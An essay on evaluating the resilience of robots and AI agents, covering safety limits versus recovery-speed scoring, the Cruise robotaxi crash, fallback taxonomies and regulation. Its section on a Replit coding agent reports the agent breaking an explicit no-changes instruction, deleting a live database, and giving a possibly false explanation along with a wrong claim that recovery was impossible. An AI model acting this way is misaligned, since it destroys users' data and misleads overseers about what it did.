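1. Before the test, set a limit for each kind of harmful event, rule breach and irreversible action.
2. Count these events from the start of the disruption until the system has held its recovered level for the required period. Include runs that never recover.
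3. Fail any system that exceeds a limit, however fast it recovers.
4. Compare recovery times among the remaining systems. If none remains, there is no winner.

| What to count | Warehouse robot | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | Collisions | Customers who miss a delivery because of a false answer |
| Rule breaches | Driving at full speed without a working distance sensor | Refunds above 50 dollars without staff approval |
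| Irreversible actions | Cutting a part in the wrong place | Deleting an order record that has no backup |

A rule breach counts as unsafe behaviour even when it causes no harm, such as when an agent uploads an unscanned file that happens to be clean. Irreversible actions count only if they were wrong or unauthorised, since some, such as sending a parcel, are part of the shop agent's job.

Some limits can be zero, but others have to allow for mistakes the agent makes even without a disruption. If the shop's agent causes a missed delivery in 0.5% of clean runs, every version of it would fail a limit of zero. The shop could instead require the rate to stay below 1% during a disruption.

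Testers can also record how close each run came to a harmful event. System B stopped about 50 centimetres from the obstacle. If later versions stop 30 centimetres away and then 10, testers will have a warning that they would not get from counting collisions.

### How an average hides harm

A weighted average of safety and speed scores lets a system make up for causing harm by recovering quickly. Suppose System A's robot collides in only 20% of runs because its sensor often comes back in time, while System B's robot never collides. The safety score is the share of runs without a collision. The speed score falls steadily from 1 for an instant recovery to 0 for a two-minute recovery.

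| | Speed score | Safety score | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| System B | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

System A wins, although it crashes in one run out of five. With equal weights, a recovery that is 1.2 seconds faster offsets one more collision in every 100 runs. Few operators would knowingly accept that trade-off. Raising the weight on safety above about 71% would put System B ahead here, but with any fixed weight below 100%, a large enough gain in speed can still offset more collisions.

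*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* contains both kinds of rule. For a single run, it calculates five ratios, covering task progress, task completion, recovery cost, stability and safety violations. The minimum acceptable ratio is 1, and the run's result is the lowest ratio minus 1. If the safety ratio is 0.5, the result is −0.5 and the run fails, even if the other four ratios are all 1.8 or higher.

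For a whole set of runs, the study averages several of the lowest ratios because using only the minimum would be too rigid. With the same two ratios, the average is 1.15 and the result is +0.15, so the system passes. The study uses this more lenient rule to calculate its figures for the highest tolerable stress.

The softer rule can also leave out rare harm because it uses the level of safety violations at a high percentile of all runs. If that were the 90th percentile, serious violations in 5% of runs would not affect the score. Averaging is reasonable for progress and effort, where a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other, but safety needs its own limit.

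### What zero events in 300 trials shows

A system that completes 300 trials without a collision may still have a collision rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no collision in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 1%. A system that collides in one run out of 200 on average would still complete 300 trials without a collision 22% of the time.

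For larger numbers of trials, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without an event | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the fault occurs. If a fleet's sensors fail 100 times a day, a 1% collision rate means about one collision a day. To support a bound of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a collision. A single collision in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

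As with the baseline, repeated runs of the same situation count for less than independent trials. If 30 situations are run ten times each and each gives nearly identical results across its runs, the bound is closer to 10%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation tested, so 300 trials in open space show little about narrow aisles.

### Fallbacks and safe states

A fallback is the reduced behaviour a system switches to when it cannot work normally. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) uses "safe state" for any state without unreasonable risk, whether the system is waiting or still working. It also classifies systems by what happens after a fault.

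| Type of response | Does the system keep working? | The robot after losing its distance sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes, at its normal level or better | A second sensor takes over |
| Fail-degraded | Yes, below its normal level | It drives slowly with a less precise sensor |
| Fail-safe | No, but it stays in a safe state | It brakes and waits |
| Fail-unsafe | It does not stay in a safe state | It drives on without seeing the obstacle |

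Each label applies to a particular combination of faults. System B is fail-safe when it loses its sensor, but not when it loses its sensor and its brakes together. A test report should therefore list the faults the test covered instead of calling the whole system fail-safe.

Whether a state is safe also depends on the surroundings. Standing still is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not if it blocks a fire exit. In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot complete its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be too high.

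### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran her over. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after the taxi hit the pedestrian | Event |
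|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 kilometres an hour, and its software mistakes this for a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect and see it already moving |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

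The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour. If it had not reacted to the slipping wheel, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

A Cruise robotaxi had stopped after hitting a pedestrian, but its fallback made it move again, dragging her 20 feet. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent traced this to three errors. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Koopman adds that one of the taxi's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

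Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The danger came from the limits of what the software could recognise, so a test that only switches off sensors or computers would probably miss it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guidelines to ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions but not a system's normal performance. To find this problem, a tester would have to simulate the collision, with a dummy under the car, and check whether the fallback still moves the car.

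*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the taxi could have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Since remote workers connected within five seconds, even a short wait would have given them a chance to intervene. But Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking roads and emergency crews, and Waymo's cars later added to congestion while waiting for confirmation at dark traffic lights. A sensible rule would require confirmation after a possible collision with a person, when moving can do the most harm, but not at every unusual junction.

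The case also shows why a recording must continue after the first stop. The taxi first sent its remote workers a three-second video that covered only the impact. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's commissioned report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, a draft press statement from that night claimed that the taxi had stopped completely right after the impact. The communications staff did not yet know that the taxi had moved again, which a 45-second video later showed. Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators and did not assess the safety of its cars.

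According to the same report, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Even five million miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate is probably below 0.6 per million miles, not how severe the first injury would be.

### A coding agent that deleted a database

Software agents can also do damage while trying to fix a problem. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He reported that he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

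When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and panicked. That account is consistent with the agent trying to repair a fault that may not have existed, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because language models can give plausible but false explanations of their actions.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. A tester who looked only at the final state could therefore record a full recovery. Under the scoring rule, the run fails because the agent broke an explicit instruction and deleted live data without knowing of any way to restore it. The platform's backup limited the damage, rather than anything the agent did.

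Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application could no longer reach customer data. Such a barrier works even when the agent misjudges the situation. A tester can test this barrier by giving an agent a broken copy of a database and recording whether any command reaches the live one.

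More generally, an agent may restore its progress by getting past a restriction that it mistook for an obstacle.

### When stopping is dangerous

One objection to the scoring rule is that stopping can itself cause harm, and that a fast recovery shortens the time people are at risk. This is true when the risk grows with time. Suppose a car has stopped in a traffic lane, where each minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that another vehicle will hit it. If driving off at once carries a 5 in 10,000 risk, waiting is safer for up to five minutes and more dangerous after that. A five-second wait for a remote check would add a risk of only about 1 in 120,000.

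The objection also holds when the system has no safe state to stop in. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car on a bend still needs its steering. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) notes that reaching a safe state may put part or all of a system out of service, and that systems without a safe state have to tolerate faults and keep working. A system's need to keep working can change from one moment to the next, since losing steering is dangerous when a car is moving at speed but not when it is parked.

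The objection does not hold for System A, because fast recovery reduces harm only if the system recovers before the harm occurs. System A was without a sensor for only one second, but the harm occurred after 0.8 seconds.

Fail-operational design removes much of the conflict between stopping and continuing. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. If one motor fails but the other can provide all the force the car normally needs, the steering is fail-operational. If the remaining motor provides less, the steering is fail-degraded, and the car may have to slow down. The warehouse robot could similarly carry a second distance sensor. If that sensor took over within 0.1 seconds, the robot could steer around the obstacle, making it safer than System A and faster to recover than either system.

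A test of such a design has to check the switch to the spare as well as the spare itself. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires the control logic to choose the right channel and to complete every step of the switch within the time to hazard. The tester should also disable whatever the main part and the spare share, and then measure how long the system can safely continue on the spare alone, because a car whose second steering motor has taken over, for example, still has to reach a place where it can stop.

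Fail-operational parts cost money, and many systems will still need to stop sometimes. The scoring rule must not reward a system for stopping whenever it is uncertain, because a robot can avoid collisions by never moving. Harm caused by stopping, such as a blocked ambulance, therefore counts towards the same limits as any other harm. The tester should also count needless stops in clean runs. If System B's sensor has 50 harmless 0.25-second gaps a day and the robot loses a minute by stopping at each one, it loses 50 minutes a day. Waiting 0.3 seconds before braking would avoid those stops and still keep the robot within its 0.8-second limit, but only where obstacles are at least 1.2 metres away.

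### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later ones. The article asks for measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as manipulated training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

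These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, and an agent that only answers questions about a shop's orders would probably not count as high-risk.

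Article 15 sets no maximum recovery time and no limit on harm during a failure. A developer could therefore report a short recovery time as evidence of resilience without showing what the system did while it was failing. A record of harmful events under each injected fault would be more useful evidence.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary but closer to the scoring rule. It calls for organisations to show that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within their stated tolerance, and that it can "fail safely", especially outside the conditions it can handle. Its suggested safety measures include response times for failures. It also calls for a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, with named people responsible for doing so. Each organisation decides how much risk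 is tolerable, so a shop or a taxi company still has to set limits before the test.
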